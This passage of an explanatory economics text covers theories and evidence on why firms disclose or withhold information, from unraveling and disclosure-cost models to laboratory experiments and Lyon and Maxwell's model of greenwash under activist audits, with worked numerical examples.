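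The probability that a manager is informed often rises over time. Investors may believe in January that a manager doesn't yet know the year's earnings, but not a week before the earnings announcement. Jiang therefore expects companies to release more bad news as the announcement gets closer. Bad news from another source, such as a company in the same industry, can also trigger disclosure.

Smith suggests that drug development fits Dye's model well. Clinical trials produce checkable results at times that outsiders can't predict, and a company whose product will have a secure monopoly loses little by publishing them. Earnings forecasts fit less well, because it is hard to see how a company could have no useful information about its own earnings. The model also treats θ as fixed, although firms can often choose whether to run a test.

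When a quarter of firms know nothing about their value and proof costs 0.1, informed firms worth less than 0.44 stay silent. The threshold would be 0.33 with doubt alone and 0.2 with cost alone, so a firm worth 0.4 stays silent only when both are present.

### Reporting successes and omitting failures

In the models so far, each firm has a single fact to reveal or hide. In Shin's *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003), as Shaofei Jiang summarizes it in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a firm may have many facts, each good or bad, and can show any selection of them. The firm reports its successes and omits its failures. The audience doesn't know how many facts the firm has, so it cannot tell an omitted failure from an outcome the firm hasn't learned yet.

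Suppose a company has three projects, each of which succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The company learns each outcome with probability 0.75 and reports only the successes it knows about. A project goes unreported if it succeeded and the company doesn't know, which has probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, or if it failed, which has probability 0.5. The chance that an unreported project succeeded is therefore 0.125/0.625, or one in five.

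A company that reports one success and says nothing about its other two projects is credited with 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 successes. Admitting that one of those projects had failed would lower this to 1.2, so the company keeps quiet about failures. As a result, a company that knows of one success and two failures gets 0.4 more credit than it deserves, while one that knows of one success and is still waiting to hear about the others gets 1.4 when it deserves 2 on average.

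As in Dye's model, the audience values firms correctly on average, but it undervalues those that know little and overvalues those hiding bad news. Most firms in Shin's model, however, disclose something true and favorable. If θ were 1, the audience would count every unreported project as a failure, and firms would gain nothing by leaving failures out. Shin's model assumes that nobody punishes a firm for what it omits, an assumption that later theories of greenwash drop.

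A firm can also withhold information by shortening its record. Shaofei Jiang studies new hedge funds, which often trade with their own money before they take outside investors. Investors don't know when this trial period began, so a manager can leave out the early weeks. Full disclosure fails because investors can't tell whether the record he shows is complete, however long it is.

A manager in this model will sometimes show early losses that he could have dropped. Suppose a fund's record looks equally good from two starting points. The manager prefers the longer version, because some funds with weaker records haven't existed long enough to match it. By showing some bad news, a firm can therefore prove that it has a lot of evidence.

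### One cost that only the firm knows

In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show that the cost of proof and doubt about what firms know, which theorists long treated as rival explanations for silence, are both special cases of one model. Each firm has its own disclosure cost, which it knows and the audience doesn't. A firm worth x with cost c discloses if x − c is at least the price of a silent firm, which is the average worth of all silent firms.

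If the cost of proving quality is positive and the same for every firm, the model is Verrecchia's. If the cost is zero for some firms and infinite for the rest, the model is Dye's, because a firm that doesn't know its quality is as unable to prove it as one facing an infinite cost. If the cost is zero for every firm, unraveling is complete.

Even Akerlof's used-car market fits this model. Keeping the car corresponds to disclosing, and selling it at the common price corresponds to staying silent. An owner who keeps his car gets only what it is worth to him, which is a fraction of what it is worth to a buyer.

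The general model also covers cases that neither older theory handles. Suppose half of firms can prove their quality for free and the other half must pay 0.4, and buyers can't tell which is which. Buyers will then pay about 0.28 for a silent firm. Firms that can prove their quality for free disclose if they are worth more than 0.28, while the others disclose only if they are worth more than 0.68. So some firms prove that they are well below average while others, worth twice as much, say nothing.

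#### When a cost does not stop unraveling

Full disclosure is possible even when proof has a cost. Suppose proof costs 10% of what the firm is worth, instead of a flat 0.1. A firm at the threshold t keeps 0.9t by disclosing and gets t/2 by staying silent. The two are equal only when t is 0, so every firm discloses. With a flat fee of 0.1, full disclosure is impossible, because a firm worth 0.05 would lose money by buying proof even if silence were worth nothing. More generally, Bertomeu and colleagues prove that if the lowest possible value is zero, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists exactly when no firm's cost exceeds its worth.

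Full disclosure can also survive a flat cost if very bad outcomes are common enough. The best firm in a silent group discloses if its value exceeds the group's average by more than the cost of proof. When values are evenly spread, this gap shrinks towards zero as the group gets smaller, so a cost of any size eventually stops further disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example with a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a bell curve and puts more weight on extreme values. For any threshold in the lower half of their distribution, the average of all firms below it is exactly 1 less than the threshold. If proof costs less than 1, the best firm in any silent group therefore prefers to pay, and no equilibrium with partial silence exists. Full disclosure can survive a cost of as much as 70% of the standard deviation of firms' values.

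*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* has a model with the opposite property, in which any positive cost of certification rules out full disclosure. People in the model differ in how recently they have observed something that keeps changing, and they can pay to certify how fresh their information is. Fresh information is worth noticeably more than information a few periods old, but once information is very old, further aging barely lowers its value, so people with stale information gain too little from certifying to justify the cost. Whether a small cost produces silence therefore depends on how much the worst firms differ from one another. Where the bad cases include disasters, as they may in drug trials or product safety, a firm with merely poor results has a strong reason to show that its results are not disastrous.

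Bertomeu and colleagues also describe a stranger route to full disclosure. Suppose proof costs 0.1 and a firm is worth 0.05. It can't afford proof, but it can publicly spend 0.05 on a report that proves nothing. If the audience takes the amount spent as the firm's worth, no firm gains by spending more, since each extra unit spent raises its price by only one unit. Every firm's worth then becomes known, but the poorest firms spend all they are worth. If they had all stayed silent, each would have kept 0.1. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that managers would settle on this arrangement.

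#### When silence has more than one price

The same market can have several equilibria. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example with two kinds of firm and a flat disclosure cost of 3. A third of firms are typically worth about 2.7 and the rest about 7.4, with some spread around each. If buyers expect the silent firms to be mostly low-value, they pay about 2.9 for a silent firm, and any firm worth more than 5.9 discloses. Most high-value firms then disclose, as buyers expected. If buyers expect many high-value firms to stay silent too, they pay about 5.8, and only firms worth more than 8.8 disclose, so this expectation is also correct. In a third equilibrium, buyers pay about 3.7 for a silent firm.

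Smith shows that all firms do at least as well in the equilibrium with less disclosure, and Bertomeu and colleagues argue that this is also the equilibrium to expect. Firms in the low-price equilibrium could ask buyers to interpret their silence as buyers would in the high-price one. Buyers would have reason to believe the request because only the firms that gain from it, and all of them, would make it. By this test, full disclosure should be expected only when no equilibrium with partial silence exists. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium in the examples with the 10% fee and the Laplace distribution, so they give a stronger result than the general condition about costs and worth.

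### Why firms also report bad news

Verrecchia's and Dye's models both predict a cutoff below which no firm discloses, but real companies often disclose bad news. To see whether random disclosure costs could explain this, Bertomeu and colleagues looked at whether managers forecast the next year's earnings, using 19,060 observations that each covered one company in one year. The forecasts averaged 0.21 standard deviations of actual earnings above what stock analysts had expected, so managers did tend to withhold bad news, but many forecasts were below the analysts' figure.

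Nobody can observe what the silent managers knew, so Bertomeu and colleagues used the earnings that companies later reported. These are public whether or not the manager made a forecast, and they should equal the manager's expectation plus an unpredictable error. The researchers fitted a standard statistical model of yes-or-no choices, and their coefficients imply a 34% chance that the manager had made a forecast when earnings matched analysts' expectations. The chance was 38% when earnings were one standard deviation better and 30% when they were one standard deviation worse. Managers often stayed silent about mildly good news, which Dye's model can't explain.

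The fitted costs average 1.8, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Managers' own expectations had a standard deviation of only 0.65, so the decision to forecast depended mostly on the cost and little on the news. Because the fitted costs vary so widely, about a third are below zero. A negative cost means the company gained something from disclosing besides a better price.

Those negative costs explain why some managers disclose bad news. A silent company is worth −0.11 in the fitted model, so a manager with worse news would get a higher price by keeping quiet, and he always does if his disclosure cost is zero or more. The negative costs imply that some managers benefit from forecasting bad news, but they don't identify the benefit. Smith suggests it could be a reputation for being forthcoming, protection from lawsuits over late disclosure, or effects on competitors or customers.

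In these models, disclosure increases or stays the same when outsiders are less sure what firms are worth. But if outsiders are already very unsure what disclosure will cost a firm, more of that uncertainty reduces disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues say research on the COVID-19 outbreak, when companies faced great uncertainty about the consequences of a forecast, is consistent with this second effect.

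The estimate assumes that a company's disclosure cost is unrelated to its news. This is doubtful, since good news about demand may attract competitors and bad news may attract lawsuits. When Bertomeu and colleagues let the two be related, the data no longer gave a single estimate. The data ruled out a correlation below about −0.15, but if the correlation is strongly positive, they fit either a high average cost or an average cost below zero. Even with the two unrelated, the model has as many unknowns as equations, so matching the data does not test it. Evidence on the costs themselves, for example from a change in the law that made silence riskier, would be a better test.

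The model also assumes that each manager must reveal everything or nothing and cares only about the current price. It leaves out the selective reporting in Shin's model and managers who plan to keep their shares.

Finally, the estimated penalty for silence comes from forecast data, not share prices. About a third of the observations included a forecast, and those forecasts averaged 0.21 above what analysts expected. If managers' expectations match the analysts' on average across all observations, then expectations at the silent companies must average 0.11 below the analysts'. Investors would infer this shortfall if they interpreted silence correctly, but the forecast data cannot show whether they did.

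## Do audiences treat silence as bad news?

Bertomeu and colleagues could estimate what silent managers were hiding, but not whether investors took this into account. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what information each silent person has and can compare it with what the audience infers from the silence.

### Silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, turned the unraveling argument into a two-player game. The sender privately sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the receiver or sends a blank message. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for accuracy, while the sender earns more when the guess is high. If receivers took a blank message to mean a 1, no sender with a 2 or higher would gain by hiding it.

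Senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones. This was reasonable, since their stated beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Those beliefs also largely explained how much each sender withheld. Many receivers guessed too high when they saw no number, and their stated beliefs were too high as well. Showing a number was free, every sender had one to show and there were no rivals, so receivers' naivety is the only usual explanation left.

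How much naivety does it take? Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. A share n of buyers infer nothing from silence and value a silent product at the overall average of 1/2. The rest know that silent sellers lie below some threshold t and value the product at t/2. If a seller receives the average of these valuations, the seller at the threshold is indifferent when

t = n × 1/2 + (1 − n) × t/2, so t = n / (1 + n).

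If one buyer in four is naive and disclosure is free, the bottom fifth of sellers stay silent, and a silent product sells for 0.2, twice its average worth. A disclosure cost of 0.1 with no naive buyers keeps the same fifth silent, but a silent product then sells for its average worth of 0.1. Silent products selling for more than their average worth are therefore the sign of naivety to look for in real markets. Even if every buyer were naive, the quality below which sellers stay silent would only rise to 1/2, so naivety can't explain why an above-average seller stays silent.

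### When the sender can choose what to show

Most firms hold more than one fact. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had 414 students at Columbia and New York University play a game that distinguishes hiding evidence from showing only the most favorable evidence. An urn is red or yellow with equal probability. The sender sees its color and some balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are As and 10% are Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares are reversed. The sender can show the receiver a limited number of the drawn balls but can't alter them. The receiver then estimates the chance, from 0 to 100, that the urn is red, and the sender earns more the higher the estimate.

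The sender could show either one or three balls, and had exactly that many, 10, or 50 to choose from. Receivers knew these numbers. Pairs split up after every round, and the results come from the last 15 of 30 rounds.

Senders with nothing to choose from could only show or hide. They showed 66% of what they could in the one-ball version and 63% in the three-ball version. Hiding a D makes no difference if the receiver is alert, because an alert receiver treats a missing ball as a D. But senders who hid only Ds would have shown 78% and 73%, so senders must also have hidden some better balls. When the message was blank, receivers overestimated the chance of a red urn by 10 points in the one-ball version and by 15 in the three-ball version, though the second figure rests on only 39 cases. Farina and colleagues measured these errors against the best possible guess, given what senders actually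 did. When receivers saw all the balls, their average errors were about 5 points too high and 3 points too low, respectively.

With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, hiding almost disappeared. Senders used at least 95% of the space they had and filled it with the best balls. A receiver who sees one ball, an A, should then give a lot of weight to how many balls the sender had. If the sender had only that ball, the chance of a red urn is 45/(45 + 10), or 82%. If the sender had 50 and always shows the best one, the chance is about 50%, because even a yellow urn would have supplied at least one A 99.5% of the time.

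Receivers' average answers were 82 in the first case and 64 in the second, so they discounted the A, but not enough. Some senders were more candid than the theory assumes, which raised the true figure slightly above 50, but receivers in this version still answered 10 points too high across all the messages they saw.

Receivers were about as naive towards cherry-picked evidence as towards silence. Cherry-picking did more damage because senders did it nearly every time they could choose which balls to show. In the versions without that choice, receivers faced hidden evidence only about a third of the time. When senders showed three balls out of 50, the correlation between the receiver's answer and the truth was 0.15, whereas it would have been 0.39 for a receiver who interpreted the messages perfectly.

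The standard models leave out the more candid senders. In the versions for which Farina and colleagues describe them, they made up between 9% and 18% of senders. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, as though they didn't want to mislead. In the version with three balls out of 10, they earned 32 points a round, against 60 for senders who always picked the best. Because such people hide good evidence when the truth is bad, forcing them to show it removes a useful clue. Farina and colleagues simulated compulsory disclosure in the one-ball game and found that the correlation would stay at 0.32 or rise only to 0.34. I would not rely on this for firms, because their managers answer to shareholders.

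In an experiment reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders with two attributes to disclose revealed more bad news than senders with one, because they expected receivers to become suspicious of a sender who showed one attribute and hid the other. Receivers did not in fact become more suspicious.

### Labels, films and health plans

Salad dressing is a cleaner test than most markets because any maker could print a fat content that shoppers would believe. American labels were voluntary until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which raised the share of foods with a label from about 66% to 99%. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared supermarket sales before and after the change. All the low-fat dressings had carried a label voluntarily and most of the fattier ones had not, much as the unraveling argument predicts.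 But the unlabeled dressings still differed widely in fat, and the fattest lost significant sales once they had to carry a label.

That loss does not prove that shoppers had been naive. Even shoppers who fully understood what a missing label implied would have had to treat all unlabeled dressings alike, so the new labels would have been worse news than they expected about the fattest and better news about the leanest. If shoppers had been naive, sales of the whole unlabeled group would have fallen. Cost is a weak explanation for the makers' silence, since labels were cheap. Some makers may have stayed silent because many of their customers wanted a rich dressing and did not regard fat as bad news.

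The evidence that audiences are naive is stronger for films. Studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, and the films they withhold tend to be poor. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 films with a wide American release and found that withheld films earned 10% to 30% more than otherwise similar ones, and that their audiences tended to be disappointed. Press screenings cost little and studios have seen their own films, so the best explanation is that filmgoers don't treat the lack of reviews as bad news. But the comparison is not an experiment, and studios may withhold films whose fans never read reviews.

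Customers may also not know that there is anything to disclose. Dranove and Jin note that most Americans don't know that hospital report cards exist, and a patient who has never heard of them can't infer anything from a hospital's silence about its score. This kind of ignorance probably mattered in Los Angeles County, where restaurants had to post hygiene grades from the late 1990s. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that sales then became more sensitive to hygiene and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell significantly. The grades would have changed less if diners had already been inferring poor hygiene from silence.

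Competition explains silence better among health plans. Jin's 2005 study of American health maintenance organizations found that they used voluntary quality reports to set themselves apart from rivals, and were less inclined to disclose in highly competitive markets. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show why competition might have this effect even when firms can prove their quality for free. In their model, two firms stand at opposite ends of a street. Customers care about distance and quality, but some want only an adequate product. If one firm is known to be good and the other proves that it is good too, more customers see the two as interchangeable and choose on price. Both firms then earn less. A good firm can therefore prefer to leave customers uncertain about its quality, even though they interpret its silence correctly.

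The model would also help explain why whole industries have fought disclosure rules. Hotz and Xiao point to American car dealers, whose lobbying in 1976 led to the end of federal inspection and disclosure rules for used cars, and to the hospital association that opposed compulsory reporting of serious medical errors in 2000. An industry with naive customers would have the same motive, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the lobbying alone.

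### When the firm doesn't know which news is good

All the studies so far assume that the firm knows what its audience wants to hear. Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, drop that assumption. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog gives the example of a politician deciding whether to publish old tax returns. Some voters may want to see a high income, as a sign of success, while others may prefer a low one, which would excuse the small amount of tax he is known to have paid.

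Consider a company whose profits are high, middling or low, and which doesn't know whether investors or a price regulator will act on the figure. Investors reward high profits and the regulator is lenient when profits are low:

| Profits | Payoff if investors act | Payoff if the regulator acts |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 0 |
| Middling | 50 | 50 |
| Low | 0 | 100 |

Each audience is equally likely to be the one that acts. Suppose companies with high or low profits stay silent and the rest disclose. Either audience then knows that a silent company is at one extreme or the other, worth 50 on average. If the audience takes off 5 because it dislikes not knowing which, a silent company gets 45 whichever audience acts. A company with middling profits does better to disclose and get 50.

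A company with high profits gets 100 or 0 by disclosing, an average of 50. If it cared only about averages, it would disclose, and so would a company with low profits. But if the company is risk-averse and values money by its square root, the gamble is worth (√100 + √0)/2 = 5, the same as a certain 25, so it prefers silence, which gives it 45. Bond and Zeng's argument requires both risk-aversion and uncertainty about the audience, because neither stops unraveling on its own.

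Silence becomes less attractive if the audience is more risk-averse. If each audience took off 30 for risk instead of 5, silence would bring only 20 and the same company would disclose.

Bond and Zeng apply the argument to breakdowns of earnings, executive pay, and environmental and social performance. It may also apply to AI developers, whose customers and regulators read the same safety results. Here silence means the news is extreme, whether good or bad. An audience that assumed the worst would misjudge half of the silent companies in the example.

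### Modesty as a sign of confidence

The Maricopa County figures that Bederson and colleagues collected imply that restaurants earned an A but declined to post it in roughly one inspection in five. Customers' naivety can't explain this, because hiding an A doesn't raise anyone's opinion of a restaurant. Posting the grade also cost little.

Bederson and colleagues' explanation is that confident restaurants choose not to disclose their grades as eager ones do. This can hold even when every diner is rational. Suppose restaurants are excellent, decent or poor, and worth 100, 60 and 0. Both excellent and decent restaurants can get an A, so diners can't tell them apart by grade. Diners also hear from friends, who always praise excellent restaurants, praise decent ones half the time and never praise poor ones.

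There is an equilibrium in which only decent restaurants post their A. Diners value a restaurant at 60 if it posts its A. If a silent restaurant is praised by their friends, they conclude that it is excellent, because poor restaurants never get praise. Otherwise they conclude that it is poor. An excellent restaurant gets 100 by staying silent and 60 by posting. A decent one gets 60 by posting but only 50 on average by staying silent, since diners would think it excellent half the time and poor the other half.

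The arrangement depends on how often friends praise decent restaurants. If they did so seven times in ten, silence would bring those restaurants 70, and they would stop posting too. Silence signals high quality only for firms whose quality audiences can learn about in another way, and only if lesser firms can't count on equally favorable reports.

Bond and Zeng's theory also predicts silence at both extremes and disclosure in the middle. In support, they cite the restaurants and a 2015 study by Luca and Smith, which found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. But probably no diners want a dirtier kitchen, and few students want a lower-ranked school. Modesty fits both cases better, since the audience agrees on what is good and the best firms can rely on their reputations.

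Sellers may also stay silent for more ordinary reasons. Dranove and Jin mention that a seller with a good score may fear having to keep disclosing after the score slips, and a restaurant with a recent A could reasonably worry about this. They also note that some high-quality sellers, such as teaching hospitals, gain little from more demand because they are already full or their prices are regulated. A famous business school with far more applicants than places is in a similar position. Maricopa's managers had to decide before the inspector began, so some may have been unsure of their grade.

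### What experience changes

Naive audiences can learn to be more skeptical. Jin and colleagues found that receivers trusted silence too much without repeated feedback. After each round, Farina and colleagues told every player the color of the urn, all the balls the sender had held and what both sides had earned. In many versions of their game, receivers grew more skeptical over the session, but senders also became more selective. Even in the last 15 rounds, receivers' answers were 5 to 12 points too high on average.

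Unraveling gets a good part of the way down the quality scale and then stops. It should go further where the same people judge the same firms often and soon find out what silence was hiding, but few real audiences get feedback that good. Investors who follow the same company for years see its results every quarter, so they should be harder to fool. A filmgoer finds out within two hours that a film is bad, but has to connect that with the missing reviews. A diner rarely learns the rating of a restaurant that doesn't display one, and in England the restaurants with the lowest ratings seldom display theirs. A patient may choose a surgeon only once and never see the unpublished record.

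## Greenwash when an activist may audit

In Farina and colleagues' laboratory game, senders who showed only their best evidence faced no penalty, even though receivers learned after each round what they had left out. Companies take a bigger risk, because campaign groups check their claims, and a company caught telling half the story may face bad press or a boycott. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, built what they believe is the first economic model of this situation. In their model, the threat of exposure always reduces the number of half-truths, but it leads some firms to disclose everything and others to say nothing.

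### True statements that mislead

Lyon and Maxwell think that activists who complain of greenwash usually mean that companies present true facts out of context. Dictionaries tend to miss this by defining greenwash as a kind of disinformation, which suggests false statements. One of their examples, from a 2003 list of the worst greenwashers, is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment systems as a sign of environmental progress. It had installed them on only 3 of its 26 ships, and those three sailed to Alaska, where state law set the strictest standards in the industry. The claim was true, but it would have given customers too good an impression of the fleet.

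Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as disclosing positive information about a company's environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the negative, "so as to create an overly positive corporate image". This definition excludes companies that disclose nothing about their record, however bad it is, and companies that lie by inventing successes.

Half-truths of this kind are common. In 2007 Terrachoice, an environmental marketing firm, examined the green claims on 1,018 products in North American superstores and judged all but one to be false or potentially misleading. The most common fault, in 57% of products, was calling a product green because of one attribute, such as recycled content, while ignoring others, such as the energy and water used to make it. Terrachoice noted that such claims are not usually false.

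### Why activists attack companies that boast

Lyon and Maxwell observe that activists often treat companies that advertise their good deeds more harshly than those that don't. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists held a mock awards ceremony for greenwash. BP won the top prize for its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, which promoted its investments in renewable energy and left out its search for oil. Exxon, then one of the loudest skeptics about climate change, attracted less attention. Managers seem to have noticed. When Peloza interviewed managers in charge of corporate social responsibility in 2005, many said they made little or no effort to publicize their companies' good works, because people might see the publicity as self-serving.

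Two oil companies are a small sample, but King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found the same pattern in data on corporate boycotts. Companies that had tried to build a socially responsible image were more likely to become targets. King and McDonnell argue that a good image raises expectations, so bad behavior stands out more, and that activists choose reputable firms because targeting them brings more publicity. Gilad (2013), in *Why Would the Social Behavior of Good Firms Improve*, reviewing an earlier version of the work, pointed out that irresponsible firms attract less attention and so face little pressure to improve.

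In earlier economic models of activism, activists punish firms for doing harm. Lyon and Maxwell instead assume an activist who punishes firms for hiding a failure behind a success. They do not try to explain why the activist does this, but work out how firms respond.

### The game

Consider a paper company with two activities that affect the environment, its forestry and its discharges into a river. Each activity either succeeds, which is worth u to the company, or fails, which is worth a smaller amount d. Everyone knows that each succeeds with probability r, the company's prior reputation. By the time the company reports, its managers have learned the outcome of each activity with probability θ, the informed probability. Investors know θ but not what the managers have learned. The managers can disclose any outcome they know but can't invent one, because outsiders can check whatever they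 report.

Investors then set the share price at the company's expected value, given the report. Later, everything becomes public. The managers want the price to be as high as possible until then, perhaps because their bonuses depend on it.

If the report contains a success but doesn't account for both activities, the activist investigates. With probability α, the investigation establishes what the managers knew, and if they were hiding a failure, the activist runs a campaign that costs the company P. The probability α covers every step that has to succeed, from starting the investigation to making the campaign work. The company faces no penalty if it reported a success and didn't know how the other activity turned out, or if it stayed silent.

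The model includes an audit because punishing a half-truth requires evidence of what the company knew at the time. Waiting until everything is public would show the activist that the river project failed, but not whether the managers knew this when they boasted about the forests.

Campaigns do impose costs. *The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, 2025) studies allegations by campaign groups that companies had made misleading environmental or social claims. Negative press coverage increased after the allegations. Share prices fell, especially when the allegations concerned environmental issues that mattered to the companies' finances.

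The company's behavior depends on how the expected penalty compares with what there is to gain. Lyon and Maxwell call this the cost-benefit ratio of greenwash, or η:

η = αP / (u − d).

The numerator of η is the expected penalty. The denominator is the most a company could gain by hiding a failure, which it would get if investors were certain the hidden activity had succeeded. If a success is worth $10 million more than a failure, a campaign would cost the company $40 million, and the chance of being caught is one in ten, then the expected penalty is $4 million and η is 0.4.

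Most companies have an easy decision. A company that knows only of successes reports them, and one that knows of no successes stays silent. The choice is difficult only for a company that knows one activity succeeded and the other failed. It can report both outcomes, report only the success, or say nothing. Lyon and Maxwell rule out a fourth option, reporting only the failure, by assuming that investors would conclude that such a company had no success to report.

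Without the activist, this would be Shin's model with two projects, and every company with a mixed record would report only its success.

### The choice facing a firm with a mixed record

To simplify the arithmetic, let a success be worth 1 and a failure 0. The choice then depends on how much credit investors give for an activity a company doesn't mention.

Suppose companies with mixed records report only their successes. As with the unreported projects in Shin's model, an unmentioned activity is then either unknown to the managers or a known failure, which together have probability (1 − θ) + θ(1 − r) = 1 − rθ. It is an unknown success with probability r(1 − θ), so it is worth

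q = r(1 − θ) / (1 − rθ).

A company with a mixed record therefore has three possible payoffs:

- If it tells all, it gets 1, for the success.
- If it tells only the success, it gets 1 + q − η. Investors give it full credit for the success and partial credit for the other activity, but it risks the penalty.
- If it says nothing, it gets 2q, partial credit for both activities.

Compared with telling all, greenwash gains q, the undeserved credit for the failure. Compared with saying nothing, it gains 1 − q, the extra credit that the success earns once investors know about it. Each gain has to be at least as large as the expected penalty, so companies with mixed records always greenwash only if

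η ≤ q and η ≤ 1 − q.

Either q or 1 − q is always at most 0.5, so when η is above 0.5, there is no level of reputation at which every company with a mixed record greenwashes.

A company with a poor reputation (a low q) gains little by hiding its failure, since investors already assume that whatever it doesn't mention probably failed. A company with an excellent reputation (a q close to 1) gains little by announcing its success, since investors already assumed it had succeeded. Companies in the middle gain from both, so a given penalty deters them least.

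If the penalty is large enough to rule out greenwash, the company compares 1 with 2q. It tells all when q is below a half and says nothing when q is above a half. In terms of reputation, it says nothing when

r > 1 / (2 − θ).

### A worked example

The table below shows what two companies would receive for each choice if the penalty ratio were low (0.1) or high (0.6). The figures are this reference's own calculations from Lyon and Maxwell's formulas, assuming managers know each outcome half the time (θ = 0.5). Under that assumption, q = r/(2 − r), so the company with a reputation (r) of 0.3 has a q of 0.18, and the one with a reputation of 0.8 has a q of 0.67.

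| Choice with a mixed record | r = 0.3, η = 0.1 | r = 0.3, η = 0.6 | r = 0.8, η = 0.1 | r = 0.8, η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tell only the success | 1.08 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 1.20 |
| Say nothing | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.33 | 1.27 |

When η is 0.1, both companies greenwash, so each makes one disclosure. When η is 0.6, the company with the weaker reputation discloses everything, which takes two disclosures, while the company with the stronger reputation discloses nothing.

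The company with the weaker reputation would be worth only 0.35 if it said nothing, because investors would assume that both of its activities had probably failed. It needs to prove its success, and once greenwash is too dangerous, it can do that safely only by admitting its failure as well. The company with the stronger reputation is worth 1.27 if it says nothing. It does better to stay silent, because full disclosure would prove a success that investors mostly took for granted and reveal a failure they didn't expect.

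The payoff for a given choice changes between the columns by more than the penalty does, because prices also depend on what other companies do. Consider a company with a reputation of 0.8 that reports one success. When η is 0.1, investors know that some such companies are hiding a failure, so they value the other activity at 0.67. When η is 0.6 and nobody greenwashes, a company that reports one success must not know how its other activity turned out, so investors value that activity at 0.8. The price of a silent company falls from 1.33 to 1.27, because the silent group then includes companies with mixed records, which are worth 1.

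#### When only some firms greenwash

These price changes can make companies in identical positions behave differently. Suppose η is 0.25 and 1,000 companies have a reputation of 0.3. On average, 150 of them know of one success and nothing else, and 105 have a mixed record.

It is not an equilibrium for all 105 companies with mixed records to greenwash, or for none of them to. If all 105 greenwashed, 255 companies would report a single success, and the other activity would have succeeded at only 45 of them (0.3 × 150). Investors would value the unmentioned activity at 45/255, or 0.18, which is less than the expected penalty of 0.25, so the greenwashers would do better to report their failures too. If none of the 105 greenwashed, investors would value the unmentioned activity at 0.3, which is more than the penalty, so companies with mixed records would do better to greenwash.

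In equilibrium, 30 of the 105 companies greenwash and 75 disclose everything. Investors then see 180 companies reporting a single success. Of these, 45 also succeeded at the other activity, so investors value that activity at 45/180, or 0.25. This equals the expected penalty, so a company with a mixed record gets 1 either way. Economists call this split a mixed strategy. It can mean that each company greenwashes with a probability of about 29%, or that about 29% of the companies always greenwash and the rest never do.

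The same thing happens when companies have strong reputations, except that the alternative to greenwash is silence. For companies with a reputation of 0.8 and an η of 0.4, about 36% of those with mixed records say nothing and the rest greenwash. If more of them stayed silent, a single reported success would become more believable and the share price of silent companies would fall, so greenwash would become more attractive.

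The next table shows how companies with different reputations respond as the penalty increases.

| Reputation (r) | Credit for an unmentioned activity (q) | All greenwash until η reaches | Alternative to greenwash | None greenwash once η reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | tell all | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | tell all | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | say nothing | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | say nothing | 0.35 |

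As the penalty η rises, companies with very good or very bad reputations stop greenwashing first. Companies with a reputation of 2/3, the dividing line between those that switch to full disclosure and those that switch to silence, stop last. They always greenwash until η reaches 0.5 and sometimes do until it reaches 0.67. Above that, no company greenwashes in this example. If managers are better informed, eliminating greenwash requires a higher penalty, but an η of 1 is always enough.

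### What a tougher activist achieves

Lyon and Maxwell prove that a higher expected penalty never increases greenwash and can reduce it. When it does reduce greenwash, companies above the line r = 1/(2 − θ), which they call "uninformed greens", become more likely to disclose nothing. Companies below the line, which they call "informed browns", become more likely to disclose everything.

The names are a little misleading because the line depends on both reputation and knowledge. With θ at 0.5, the line is at 0.67, so a company with a reputation of 0.6 counts as an informed brown even though its managers know no more than those of an uninformed green. When θ rises to 0.9, the line rises to 0.91, and a company with a reputation of 0.8 moves from the green side to the brown side.

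An activist who wants companies to disclose more should therefore target those that people already expect to do badly. Attacking a company with a good reputation may silence it. As evidence that dirty industries disclose more under pressure, Lyon and Maxwell cite oil companies' annual reports after the Exxon Valdez spill and companies' answers to investors' questions about carbon. Their evidence that greener firms stay silent is thinner, and consists mainly of managers' accounts of why they don't promote their good works.

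However, less disclosure does not necessarily leave investors worse informed. When η rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in the worked example, companies with a reputation of 0.8 and a mixed record stop reporting their success. Each is worth 1, and investors now price it at 1.27, which is closer than the earlier 1.67 (before any penalty). Investors also stop suspecting companies that honestly report their only known success of hiding a failure, so the price of those companies rises from 1.67 to the correct 1.80. Some companies lose, including those whose managers know nothing about either activity. These are worth 1.60 on average, but their price falls from 1.33 to 1.27.

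Across all companies with this reputation, the average squared difference between the price and the company's expected value, given what its managers know, falls from 0.107 to 0.071. Investors price these companies about a third more accurately by this measure, although they receive fewer facts. Pricing improves because greenwash had put companies with mixed records into a group of much better ones. People who care about the river or the forest itself gain less, since they no longer hear about the success and never heard about the failure.

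#### Do cleaner firms disclose more?

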